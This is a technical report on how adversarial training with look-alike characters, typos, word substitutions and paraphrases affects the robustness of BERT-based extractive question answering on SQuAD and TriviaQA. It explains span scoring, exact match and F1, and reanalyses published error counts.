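# Effects of adversarial training on the robustness of BERT-based question answering to typos, word substitutions and paraphrases

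## How BERT answers questions and how its errors are counted

Extractive question answering systems answer a question by copying a continuous stretch of words from a given passage. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, soon became a standard basis for such systems. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that it scored above the human reference on the best-known test, which uses clean, edited text. BERT models make more mistakes when the question contains typos, when near-synonyms replace words in the passage, or when someone rewords the passage's sentences. Researchers call such a change a perturbation if it is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. One remedy is adversarial training, which usually means training the model on perturbed text as well. Judging whether it worked requires care about what counts as an error and what the error count is compared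 with.

Most of the evidence comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. One of its passages defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is *gravity*. Another question, about where droplets collide with ice crystals, has the answer *within a cloud*. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage, called an answer span.

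For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the text. The interface blocked copying and pasting and reminded the workers to use their own words, so the questions differ in wording from the passages. In a sample of 192 questions, 33% depended on a synonym and 64% on a different sentence structure. A model trained on clean SQuAD has therefore already seen some rewording, but presumably very few misspellings. Version 1.1 contains only questions that can be answered from the passage, and version 2.0 adds more than 50,000 unanswerable ones.

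The other relevant dataset, *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), was built in the opposite order. The researchers collected 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, such as what solid CO2 is commonly called (*dry ice*), then searched Wikipedia and the web for documents containing the answers. The documents are long, 2,895 words on average, and can contain the answer string without supporting the answer. When the researchers checked, the text supported the answer for about 80% of the Wikipedia questions and 75% of the web questions. In *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021) compared several kinds of perturbation on both datasets. They used the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, converted it to SQuAD's format and removed answers without evidence.

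### From text to answer span

BERT is an encoder, a network that turns each unit of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the units to its left and right. Its makers first trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the units and having it predict them. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to one task with labelled examples. The base version has 110 million parameters and the large version 340 million.

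BERT's tokenizer first splits the text into WordPiece units, which come from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 common words and word fragments. It keeps a word whole if the word is in the vocabulary and otherwise splits it into fragments. A typo can therefore turn one familiar unit into several that rarely occur together.

The software next joins the question and passage into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two parts. The vector for any unit can then depend on every other unit, so a change several sentences away from the answer can alter the scores at the answer. Using context from both sides improves accuracy. When Devlin and colleagues trained a version in which each unit could use only the text to its left, the F1 score on SQuAD (a measure of word overlap, defined below) fell from 87.9 to 77.8.

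Fine-tuning for question answering adds just two new vectors, S for "start" and E for "end". If T_i is the final vector of unit i, the probability that the answer starts there is

P_start(i) = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_j exp(S·T_j)

where the sum runs over all positions in the passage. The end probability has the same form with E in place of S. Suppose a passage had only three units, with start scores S·T_i of 1, 2 and 5. Their start probabilities would be about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94.

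The system gives each span from token i to token j, where j ≥ i, the score S·T_i + E·T_j and returns the span with the highest score. This span also has the largest product of start and end probabilities, because the softmax denominators are the same for every span.

The loss for one training example, with correct start s and correct end e, is

L = −log P_start(s) − log P_end(e)

In the three-unit example, the start term is about 0.07 if the third unit is the correct start and about 3.1 if the second one is. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, including those of the original network, to reduce the average loss. Some software averages the start and end terms instead of adding them.

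Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three passes over the data and reported that training a SQuAD model takes around 30 minutes on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors. For SQuAD 2.0, they used the front marker to represent "no answer". The system returns a real span only if its score exceeds the marker's by a threshold, which they tuned on the development set.

### Exact match and F1

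Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. Before comparing, the scoring script removes punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*, and puts everything in lower case. F1 gives partial credit. It treats both answers as bags of words:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the model's answer + words in the reference answer)

Where a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The reported F1 is the average over all questions.

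Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two human answers to the same question, *monsoon trough* and *movement of the monsoon trough*. If the longer one is the only reference and the model gives the shorter one, exact match is 0. Without *the*, the reference has four words and the model's answer has two, both of which are in the reference, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67. An answer from the wrong part of the passage, with no words in common with the reference, would score 0 on both measures.

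People often disagree about where an answer span should begin and end, so some of the errors counted against a model are probably harmless. One crowdworker's answers, scored against the others', reached only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, mostly because of inessential words at the edges. On the SQuAD 1.1 development set, BERT scored 80.8% exact match and 88.5% F1 in its base version, and 84.1% and 90.9% in its large version.

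The definition of an error also varies between papers. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used a stricter rule to select examples for their error analysis. They counted an answer to an answerable question as right only if it matched exactly, and as wrong only if its F1 was 0 or the model declared the question unanswerable. *Monsoon trough* would count as neither right nor wrong. Counting every failure of exact match as an error will produce a higher count from the same outputs, so error counts from two papers are comparable only if both use the same rule.

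If a perturbation to the passage changes the answer span, a model that finds the right place will copy out the altered string and be marked wrong. Wu, Arendt and Volkova avoided this by leaving the answer unchanged.

### Encoders in 2026

Generative models, which compose an answer word by word, now dominate most language applications. Encoders such as BERT are still used largely because they need little compute to process large volumes of text. They have also improved since BERT. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists SQuAD 2.0 F1 scores of 76.3 and 81.8 for the base and large versions of the original BERT, 86.7 and 89.8 for the two sizes of ModernBERT (a 2024 redesign), and 89.2 and 90.9 for the paper's own encoder.

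Large generative models do well on the same dataset without fine-tuning. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) measured 85.2% exact match for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which now have stronger successors, and 94.2% for a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. These figures are not directly comparable with the F1 scores above, and exact match penalizes models that phrase answers in their own words. Claude's answers to 888 answerable questions matched no reference, but another language model judged 95% of them complete and supported by the passage.

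A small encoder can still outperform generative models at extracting the right words from a text. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, trained a ModernBERT with 150 million parameters to mark relevant spans in research papers. It reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, against 48.7 for the best generative model they tested. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test had only 100 query–passage pairs and did not include the strongest commercial models. Robustness results for the 2018 BERT also may not carry over to these newer encoders, whose pre-training is very different.

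### Two meanings of adversarial training

The term covers two procedures that have less in common than the name suggests. In the simpler one, the researcher perturbs training examples before training starts and fine-tunes on the results, alone or together with the originals. Write x for an input (question plus passage), y for its correct span, θ for the model's parameters, D for the clean examples and D′ for the perturbed ones. With both sets in use, the objective is

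min over θ of the average of L(θ, x, y) over all (x, y) in D and D′

This is ordinary fine-tuning on different data, and the changes to the text don't have to be chosen to fool the model. For one of their perturbations, Wu, Arendt and Volkova replaced a random quarter of the words in a passage without using the model. Other researchers attack a model trained on clean data and add the examples that fool it to the training set. These examples are harder, but they can also stay fixed once training begins. The only extra step is recomputing the start and end labels, since a perturbed passage may split into a different number of units.

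The other procedure comes from work on images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) in D of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here A(x) is the set of permitted perturbations of x. The inner step searches for the perturbation that gives the current model its highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. The worst perturbation then changes, and the search begins again. In principle, this guarantees that if the inner maximum is small for an example, no permitted perturbation of it can do much harm. The simpler procedure lowers only the average loss over whichever perturbations the researcher generated.

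The gradient of the loss shows which way to adjust each pixel in an image, but words have no in-between values to adjust. If each of ten words in a passage can be kept or replaced with one of five substitutes, there are 6¹⁰ versions of the passage, about 60 million, and finding the one the model handles worst for certain would mean running the model on all of them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, judge that this search takes too much computation to repeat at every training step. Some methods search among word vectors instead, but they write that the simplest and most common approach in language processing is to add adversarial examples to the training set. Most studies of typos, word substitutions and paraphrases likewise add some kind of perturbed examples, so "adversarial training" without qualification refers to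 this approach throughout the report.

### Excess errors and recovered share

An error count after adversarial training is hard to interpret alone, because the model would make some of those errors on clean text anyway. Two quantities help:

excess errors = errors of the clean-trained model on perturbed text − its errors on clean text

recovered share = (errors after clean training − errors after adversarial training) / excess errors

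Both error counts in the numerator of the recovered share must come from the same perturbed test. A share of 1 means that the adversarially trained model makes as many errors on perturbed text as the clean-trained model makes on clean text. A share of 0 means that adversarial training left the number of errors on perturbed text unchanged, and a negative share means that it increased them.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova published the error counts used here, but not the calculations based on them. Their BERT model, trained on clean text, made 1,732 errors on clean SQuAD text. It made 4,028, an excess of 2,296, when they replaced a quarter of the characters in each passage with look-alikes, which appear identical on screen but have different codes. After training on passages perturbed in the same way, the model made 1,856 errors on the perturbed test, so the recovered share is (4,028 − 1,856) / 2,296,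 or 95%. Perturbing only half the training examples left 1,931 errors, a share of 91%. The 54% fall in total errors from 4,028 to 1,856 understates the result, because the model made 1,732 errors even on clean text.

The recovered share becomes useless when the perturbation adds few errors. Paraphrasing the passages raised the same model's errors from 1,732 to 1,766, an increase of 34. A difference of 17 errors, which could easily come from the randomness of fine-tuning, would move the recovered share by 50 percentage points. Raw counts are more informative in such cases. The recovered share also doesn't include any harm that adversarial training does to performance on clean text, which must be tested separately.

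Excess errors are also a net figure, the number of answers that became wrong minus the number that became right. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro tested models on passages that Wikipedia's editors had revised, and found that some revisions turned right answers into wrong ones and others did the opposite. An excess of 34 could therefore come from several hundred changed answers.

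## Producing typos, word substitutions and paraphrases

A short passage from SQuAD illustrates how researchers perturb text. It comes from the Wikipedia article on force, which Stanford's *Explore SQuAD* lists in the development set, which researchers use for testing. The first of the passage's three sentences is about how statistical mechanics connects two kinds of force. The second is about heat in closed systems, and the third begins "According to the Second law of thermodynamics". One question about the passage is "What is the law of thermodynamics associated with closed system heat exchange?" A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face gives the reference answers as *Second*, *Second law* and *Second law of thermodynamics*.

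Wu, Arendt and Volkova printed the first sentence in its original form and with each of their three perturbations. The second half of the sentence is enough to see the differences:

| Version | Second half of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | microscopic conservative forces is described by detailed treatment with statistical mechanics |
| Look-alike characters | (looks the same as the original) |
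| Word substitution | insects conservative troops is referred by detailed treatment with statistical mechanics |
| Paraphrase | microscopic conservative forces is described in detail by statistical mechanics |

Researchers can perturb the question instead. A typo generator might produce "What is the kaw of thermodynamics associated with cloaed system hest exchange?" In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) changed *associated with* to *related to* in the correctly spelled question, and a model that had answered the original correctly changed its answer to *nonconservative forces*.

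### Altering the question or the passage

In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) altered only the questions. They wanted to imitate the errors introduced when people type a question, dictate it or put it through a translation system, and these errors don't affect Wikipedia passages. They used 1,190 questions from the SQuAD development set that already had professional translations into ten languages.

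Altering the question is also less work than altering the passage, because the answer span keeps its wording and position. However, questions are short (the example has 12 words), so a single typo damages a larger share of the question than it would of the passage.

Altering the passage makes sense if the documents contain errors or if someone might tamper with them, but it is harder to do well. Gan and Ng left it for future work because the software would have to change words across several sentences while keeping the meaning of the whole. Most SQuAD passages also serve several questions. For example, another question about the force passage has the answer *statistical mechanics*, which is in the first sentence. If the answer has to stay intact, each question needs its own perturbed copy of the passage.

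Wu, Arendt and Volkova kept the answer intact, but this rule protects more text from paraphrasing than from typos or word substitutions. Their paraphraser works on whole sentences, so they left the entire sentence containing the answer unchanged. For the thermodynamics question, it could rewrite the first two sentences but not the third, the only one needed to find the answer. Their test therefore mostly measures whether a model handles rewording around the answer sentence, which is probably one reason paraphrasing added only 34 errors.

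Leaving the answer unchanged may also give the model a shortcut. Suppose software replaces a quarter of the letters in a passage with look-alikes but leaves the answer, *Second law of thermodynamics*, intact. The chance that another given run of 25 letters stays unchanged is 0.75²⁵, less than one in a thousand. The answer would usually be the longest unchanged stretch in the passage, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of such passages could learn to look for clean text instead of using the question. The clue is weaker for short answers and after word substitution, since a given run of four words stays unchanged 32% of the time when a quarter of the words are replaced.

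Wu, Arendt and Volkova don't report a check for this shortcut, so the shortcut may account for some of the 95% recovered share for look-alikes. One test is to leave a second, random stretch of each test passage clean and see whether the model starts choosing that stretch. Another is to perturb the answer as well and score the position the model selects instead of the string.

### Changing characters

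The simplest typo generators simulate hitting the wrong key. The one in *NoiseQA* corrupts each word with a probability of 25%, replacing a random character with a neighbour from the same row of a standard keyboard, so *law* can become *kaw* and *heat* can become *hest*. Researchers can also choose which words to corrupt. Ravichander and colleagues made one version with typos only in function words, such as articles and pronouns, and another with typos only in nouns and adjectives.

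Lists of human misspellings offer more natural errors. Ravichander and colleagues started with 4,518 pairs of words and misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. They wanted typing slips (*adn* for *and*), not mistaken beliefs about spelling (*recieve* for *receive*), so their filter kept only inserted or missing characters, swaps of two adjacent characters and neighbouring-key errors. It then discarded misspellings that sound like the correct word, since these are more likely to be mistaken beliefs. This left 1,742 misspellings of 1,489 words. The filter agreed with the human label on 83 of 100 examples.

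A list of misspellings covers only the words on it, and the software inserts the errors into sentences where nobody made them. To collect typos where people naturally make them, Ravichander and colleagues had three people retype the questions. The typists could see the original question but not their own typing, so they couldn't correct it. Of the retyped questions, 51.6% differed from the original by at least one character and 25.7% by at least two. Nearly half had no errors, so the average drop in performance across the whole set understates the drop on questions that contain typos.

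Neighbouring-key errors may be a poor model of the typos people make. Ravichander and colleagues searched 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers for unintended non-standard spellings and found 124. The largest group, 55, involved apostrophes, as in *its* for *it's*. They attributed only 31 of the 124 to typing, including ten missing characters, nine swaps of adjacent characters, five extra characters and one neighbouring-key error. The sample is small, but typos generated for training should probably include missing, extra and swapped characters too. SQuAD's own questions contain a few such errors, including *strenght* and *gradiient* in questions about force.

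A different kind of perturbation replaces letters with look-alike characters. These exist because Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, encodes each alphabet separately. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of *paypal* written with a Cyrillic *а*, and shows that *scope* can be written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Fraudsters use such strings in phishing and spam.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova replaced 25% of the characters in each passage with look-alikes from one of the Unicode Consortium's lists. Their study is the best-known comparison of character, word and sentence perturbations, but it includes no typos. People hardly ever type a Cyrillic letter into an English word by accident, and typos, unlike look-alikes, change how the text looks. The study's character results therefore apply to deliberate tampering that a reader cannot see.

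Not every letter has a convincing look-alike. A table from IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, includes *a*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *g* and *h* but not *b* or *f*. Wu, Arendt and Volkova used a different list, which presumably also has gaps. They don't explain whether their 25% refers to all characters or only to those with a look-alike.

Software can often undo look-alike character substitutions before the text reaches the model. The Unicode Consortium publishes a procedure that replaces each character with a standard representative and treats two strings as confusable if the results match. This procedure is meant for comparing strings, not cleaning text. For example, it turns the digit 1 into a lower-case *l*, which would ruin the dates in a Wikipedia passage. A safer cleaning step would replace only non-Latin letters inside otherwise Latin words. If this works, there is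 much less reason for adversarial training on look-alikes than on typos, which can't be reversed as simply.

### Replacing words

Wu, Arendt and Volkova replaced a random 25% of the words in each passage with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from which words occur near each other in large collections of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if their meanings differ. The method turned *microscopic* into *insects*, *forces* into *troops* and *described* into *referred*. *Troops* is a reasonable substitute for *forces* in a text about an army but not in one about physics. GloVe has only one vector per spelling, so the method makes the same replacement in both.

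Opposites and members of the same series also tend to appear in similar contexts. A close neighbour of *second* may well be *third*, and one of *increases* may be *decreases*. The first swap would change the correct answer to the thermodynamics question if the answer were not protected. The second would reverse what the passage says about entropy while leaving the text of the answer unchanged.

A paraphrase database is more likely to preserve meaning. Gan and Ng used PPDB, which contains millions of automatically extracted pairs of words or phrases with similar meanings. Of its six sizes, the larger ones cover more phrases but are less accurate. Gan and Ng chose the XL size and looked up every phrase of up to six words from a question, leaving out single function words. They kept pairs with an equivalence score above 0.25, a threshold they deliberately set low to get more options, although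 this also let in more mistakes. Phrase pairs also allow changes that single-word neighbours cannot make, such as replacing *associated with* with *related to*.

Pasting a PPDB phrase straight into a sentence may make it ungrammatical, so Gan and Ng gave the phrases to a neural network that rewrote the question around them. They also describe earlier work by Rychalska and colleagues (2018), who replaced an important word in the question with a synonym from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary, and from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. People checked these replacements, which are meant to keep the question's meaning, but Gan and Ng note that the replacements can still change a model's answer from correct to wrong.

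Language models can also generate replacements from the surrounding words. BERT learned to predict hidden words in its initial training, so it can produce candidates for *microscopic* if that word is hidden in the example sentence. The result is more likely to be fluent than *insects conservative troops*. Wu, Arendt and Volkova mention using language models in future work to fix the grammar of their substitutions. However, a fluent replacement can still change the meaning. "The first law of thermodynamics" is good English and would be a likely suggestion for the hidden word in the third sentence. A sensible compromise is to take candidates from a source of synonyms and rank them with a language model, so that each replacement has to be both a listed synonym and fluent in context.

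### Rewriting sentences

Wu, Arendt and Volkova paraphrased text with the Improved ParaBank Rewriter, which treats paraphrasing as translation from English into English. They split the passage into sentences, rewrote each sentence that didn't contain the answer and rejoined the text. In the example, *connection* became *link* and "described by detailed treatment with" became "described in detail by". A user can also stop the rewriter from using particular words, which the researchers did in a later attack on words that mattered to the model.

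The rewriter handles one sentence at a time, so the wording can become inconsistent across the passage. It changed *nonconservative* to *non-conservative* in the first sentence, but if the answer is in the third sentence, that sentence keeps the old spelling. The mismatch doesn't matter to a person, but it might affect a model that relies on matching words.

Back-translation paraphrases a sentence without a paraphrasing system by translating it into another language, called the pivot, and back into English. Ravichander and colleagues used German as the pivot to imitate a user who asks a question through a translation system. In "What has a Lama determined to do?", *determined* became *decided*. For a more realistic version, they ran the professional translations of their 1,190 questions through Google's translation engine. One result was "What is a llama determined to do?", which is about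 an animal's state of mind instead of a monk's decision.

The choice of pivot language affects how much the text changes. *Enhancing Question Answering Systems with Rephrasing Strategies* (2024) compares several pivots on sets of 54 SQuAD questions. With French alone, 75.93% of the questions came back essentially unchanged. With Chinese and Dutch together, 29.63% were unchanged, 61.11% were valid paraphrases, and the remaining five questions (about 9%) were wrong or ungrammatical. Vietnamese and Indonesian together changed the meaning of many questions. The samples are too small to rank the languages, but a model can do well on a set like the French one, where three-quarters of the "paraphrases" are copies, without being robust to paraphrasing.

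To get more varied paraphrases, Gan and Ng trained a network that takes a question and a suggested word or phrase to use in the paraphrase. They used about 350,000 question pairs from WikiAnswers and 280,000 from Quora. For each pair, they picked a phrase found only in the second question and trained the network to produce the second question from the first question and that phrase. They left the suggestion blank in some examples so that the network could also work without one. The network can copy words from the original question, which helps with names and technical terms.

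To paraphrase a SQuAD question, they supplied suggestions from PPDB and then filtered the output with a separate model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The threshold depended on the purpose:

| Purpose | Source of suggestions | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions close to the original | PPDB | 0.95 |
| Training questions for that test | PPDB | 0.90 |
| Training questions that resemble a misleading part of the passage | The passage | 0.83 |

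Gan and Ng lowered the threshold for training to get more varied questions, accepting that more of them would be wrong. The paraphrases in the last row of the table needed the lowest threshold because words from the passage can be very different from those in the question. For these paraphrases, software identified the type of the answer, such as a date or a person, and found sentences containing another item of that type. It then supplied phrases from those sentences to the network. The matching test set has only 56 questions, which Gan and Ng wrote by hand.

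### Checking that the answer still holds

A wrong answer on a perturbed passage is evidence of poor robustness only if the original answer is still correct. Wu, Arendt and Volkova had two annotators examine a random sample of 100 perturbed SQuAD passages. The annotators could not distinguish passages with look-alikes from the originals. They judged that word substitution preserved the meaning in 65% of cases and paraphrasing in 83%, and noted that the substituted text was often ungrammatical. If each percentage comes from 100 passages, the margin of error is about nine percentage points for word substitution and seven for paraphrasing.

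These figures measure changes to the passage's meaning, not whether a particular question can still be answered from it. Replacing *forces* with *troops* ruins the first sentence of the example, but the thermodynamics question doesn't depend on that sentence. The share of questions that lost their answer could therefore be well below 35%. The figure is still worrying because some of the model's errors after word substitution may be reasonable responses to a passage that no longer supports the answer, and training on such passages rewards the model for guessing.

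Gan and Ng had two crowdworkers check each of 3,000 generated questions. The crowdworkers rated on a five-point scale whether the paraphrase meant the same as the original and so should have the same answer. Gan and Ng report that 78.1% were equivalent and 78.6% fluent. These percentages seem to count individual ratings, so the share that both crowdworkers approved was presumably lower. All of these paraphrases had already passed the 0.95 similarity filter, so a high automatic score does not guarantee that a paraphrase is equivalent or fluent. In one of their examples, a court that "cannot uphold" certain measures becomes one that "has not been able to" uphold them, which subtly changes a legal rule into a record of past attempts.

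For the test set, Gan and Ng kept a paraphrased question only if both crowdworkers agreed that it meant the same as the original, and they kept at most one paraphrase per original, which left 1,062 questions. They did not have anyone check the 25,000 paraphrases added to the training data for each experiment. This seems right, since a few bad training examples may do little harm, whereas a bad test question counts as an error that no amount of training should fix.

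Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 questions that BERT answered correctly in the original English but wrongly after translation from Hindi. A native speaker judged only 30 of them to be paraphrases with the same answer. In 31, the type of question had changed, and 12 were ungrammatical or meaningless. In 10, the roles were reversed, so that a question about which market the Grainger Market had replaced became one about which market had replaced it. Most of these failures were therefore due to the translation rather than BERT. The proportions don't apply to all the translated questions, because the sample contained only failures.

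The most direct way to check whether a perturbation preserves the answer is to show people the perturbed question and passage, without the reference answer, and have them mark the answer. A second group does the same with the original text, because readers often disagree about SQuAD answers even when the text is unaltered. The difference in how often the two groups match the reference answer is a fair estimate of the share of answers the perturbation destroyed.

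### Comparing severity

Wu, Arendt and Volkova perturbed 25% of characters in one condition and 25% of words in another. They chose 25% because performance levelled off there in a study of word tagging and translation by Heigold and colleagues (2018). The character condition is far harsher despite the equal percentages, as a simple calculation (not in Wu and colleagues' paper) shows. If every letter has a look-alike and software replaces each letter with a probability of 25%, a five-letter word has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of staying intact, whereas replacing 25% of words leaves 75% of them intact.

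Longer words are more likely to be altered. In the 18-word first sentence of the force passage, look-alike characters would leave an average of only 3.3 words unchanged, most of them short ones such as *the*, *is* and *by*, and fewer than one of the 12 content words. Word substitution would leave 13 or 14 of the 18 words unchanged. To alter a quarter of five-letter words, the software would have to replace about 5.6% of letters.

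The gap shrinks if many letters have no look-alike. If only half had one, and each of those had a 25% chance of replacement, a five-letter word would stay unchanged 51% of the time, still well below 75%. Because the researchers altered many more words in the character condition, a larger rise in errors there does not prove that BERT handles character changes worse than word changes. They concluded that their word substitutions and untargeted paraphrases had not been aggressive enough.

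Error rates make such comparisons easier. The character error rate is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to recover the original text, divided by the number of characters in the original. The word error rate is the same calculation with words. "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" has three wrong characters out of 33 and three wrong words out of seven, so the rates are 9% and 43%. Ravichander and colleagues measured both for their question sets:

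| Questions in *NoiseQA* | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key typos | 4.1% | 23.9% |
| Retyped by people | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Back-translated through German | 20.5% | 29.4% |
| Human translations put back into English by machine | 31.9% | 43.3% |

The artificial typos damaged about three times as many words as the real ones, and BERT lost correspondingly more accuracy on them. The artificial typos are better used as a stress test than as a forecast of what users will experience. Ravichander and colleagues point out that test designers can choose the corruption rate, either to match real typing or to make the test harder.

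The same rates are much less informative for paraphrases. Replacing *determined* with *decided* counts as an error even though the question still means the same. Swapping *Lama* for *llama* changes the meaning but counts as a single wrong character if the capital letter stays.

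## Clean and perturbed training compared on the same test

Wu, Arendt and Volkova put look-alike characters, word substitutions and paraphrases through the same training and testing procedure, so their 2021 results allow a direct comparison of the three. They started from a public copy of BERT-large that already had fine-tuning on SQuAD. For each kind of perturbation, they fine-tuned it for two more passes over one of four training sets:

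- none: the original examples
- half: the same examples, with half of the passages perturbed
- full: the same examples, with every passage perturbed
- both: all the original examples plus a perturbed copy of each

Each model then answered questions about passages that all contained the type of perturbation it had seen in training. As a baseline, a model trained on clean data answered the same questions about clean passages.

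Even the "full" models started from a BERT that had already been fine-tuned on the clean SQuAD examples. The experiment therefore measures the effect of further training on a model already trained to answer questions. Training an untuned BERT on perturbed passages alone might give different results.

### Errors on SQuAD

The rates, recovered shares and significance tests below were calculated for this report from the error counts Wu and colleagues published. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* lists 10,570 questions in the development set. This seems to be the right denominator, because dividing by it reproduces the shares of correct answers that Wu and colleagues report elsewhere in their paper.

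The paper doesn't define an error, but it probably counts every answer that doesn't exactly match a reference answer. The baseline of 1,732 errors is 16.4% of the questions, close to the 15.9% on which the original BERT-large failed to match exactly.

| Training passages perturbed | Look-alike characters | Word substitution | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,028 (38.1%) | 2,981 (28.2%) | 1,766 (16.7%) |
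| Half | 1,931 (18.3%) | 2,858 (27.0%) | 1,951 (18.5%) |
| Full | 1,856 (17.6%) | 2,941 (27.8%) | 1,966 (18.6%) |
| Both | 2,176 (20.6%) | 2,876 (27.2%) | 1,951 (18.5%) |

For look-alike characters, full perturbation gives the 95% recovered share from the earlier worked example.

Word substitution added 1,249 errors, of which the same kind of training removed 40:

(2,981 − 2,941) / (2,981 − 1,732) = 40 / 1,249 = 3%

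The other two mixtures did slightly better, at 10% for half and 8% for both, but they still left more than 1,100 excess errors.

On paraphrased passages, training with full perturbation increased errors by 200, or 1.9 percentage points. The recovered share would be −588%, a figure so large only because paraphrasing had added so few errors.

Wu and colleagues' explanation that these perturbations were not aggressive enough is reasonable for paraphrases. It doesn't explain why perturbed training failed to help with word substitution, which lowered the clean-trained model's score by 12 percentage points and so left plenty of room for improvement.

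### Half-perturbed and fully perturbed data

For look-alikes, perturbing half of the training passages worked almost as well as perturbing all of them. The difference was 75 errors, or 0.7 percentage points, probably because half of SQuAD is still a lot of data. The training set has 87,599 questions, so about 43,800 came with a perturbed passage. If each of these passages had just 400 replaceable letters, replacing a quarter of them would give the model more than four million look-alikes. The model has only a few dozen letters to learn, counting capitals, and the substitutes for each letter are usually the same, so perturbing the other half of the passages mostly repeats substitutions it has already seen.

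Wu and colleagues say this result agrees with an earlier study of word tagging and translation, *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017). That study found that taggers trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of characters replaced at random had similar accuracy on noisy text. It varied how much noise each sentence contained, whereas Wu and colleagues varied how many passages contained any, so neither finding implies the other, though they are compatible.

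The translation experiment in the same paper is a closer parallel. Heigold and colleagues swapped, scrambled or replaced characters in half of the training sentences and left the rest clean. A system that read its input as characters improved from 21.1 to 28.5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation) on similarly mixed test sentences, while its score on clean sentences barely changed, from 30.7 to 30.6. A system that read word fragments, as BERT does, improved less on the mixed sentences, from 21.9 to 25.6, and lost 1.2 points on clean ones.

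The similarity between half and full perturbation matters less for word substitutions and paraphrases, because neither amount helped much. Wu and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 50%, so it is unclear how little perturbed data would be enough for look-alikes. The whole improvement could have come from the first few thousand passages. For anyone who has to pay for perturbed data or check it by hand, 5% or 10% is a reasonable starting point.

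The "both" setting contained every example in the "full" setting and produced 320 more errors on look-alikes. As Wu and colleagues point out, it had twice as much data as the other settings, so it isn't directly comparable. Two passes over that data also meant twice as many updates to the model, which may have led to overfitting. A fair control would be a model trained on two copies of the clean data.

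### Results with ELMo and TriviaQA

Wu and colleagues repeated the SQuAD experiment using BiDAF, a 2017 question-answering network, with ELMo word vectors, and repeated the BERT experiment on TriviaQA. The clean baselines made 3,732 errors for ELMo on SQuAD and 6,089 for BERT on TriviaQA. Wu and colleagues don't give the number of TriviaQA questions after conversion, so only error counts are available for that dataset.

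| Model and test | None | Half | Full | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, SQuAD, look-alikes | 7,879 | 3,115 | 3,794 | 2,911 |
| ELMo, SQuAD, words | 5,039 | 4,855 | 4,832 | 4,730 |
| ELMo, SQuAD, paraphrases | 3,737 | 3,706 | 3,656 | 3,723 |
| BERT, TriviaQA, look-alikes | 7,608 | 5,908 | 5,880 | 5,963 |
| BERT, TriviaQA, words | 6,575 | 6,796 | 6,890 | 6,823 |
| BERT, TriviaQA, paraphrases | 6,120 | 5,924 | 6,007 | 6,081 |

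In all three experiments, perturbed training recovered nearly all of the loss from look-alikes and little or none of the loss from word substitution. With full perturbation, the recovered share of the word-substitution loss was 16% for ELMo and −65% on TriviaQA, where training added 315 errors to the 486 extra errors that word substitution had caused.

The amount of perturbed data mattered more for ELMo than for BERT. The ELMo model trained on fully perturbed passages made 679 more errors on look-alikes than the one trained on half-perturbed passages, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. On the same questions, "Both" was the best setting for ELMo but the worst of the three perturbed settings for BERT. The finding that half-perturbed training works as well as fully perturbed training therefore holds for BERT but does not generalize to ELMo.

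Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT is more robust than ELMo, but note that the two models are not directly comparable. BERT made fewer errors in every setting, but it also made 2,000 fewer on clean text. It is fairer to compare net losses as a share of the questions each model got right on clean text. With look-alikes, the net loss was 61% for ELMo and 26% for BERT. With word substitution, the figures were much closer, at 19% and 14%. Most of BERT's robustness advantage is therefore on look-alikes, and that gap also closes after adversarial training.

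The ELMo model trained on both kinds of passage made 2,911 errors on passages full of look-alike characters, 22% fewer than the clean-trained model made on clean passages. On TriviaQA, BERT trained with perturbed passages also did better on perturbed passages than the clean-trained model did on clean ones. These results are suspiciously good, because replacing a quarter of the characters shouldn't make a passage easier to understand. The models may have learned a shortcut, finding the answer by looking for unaltered text.

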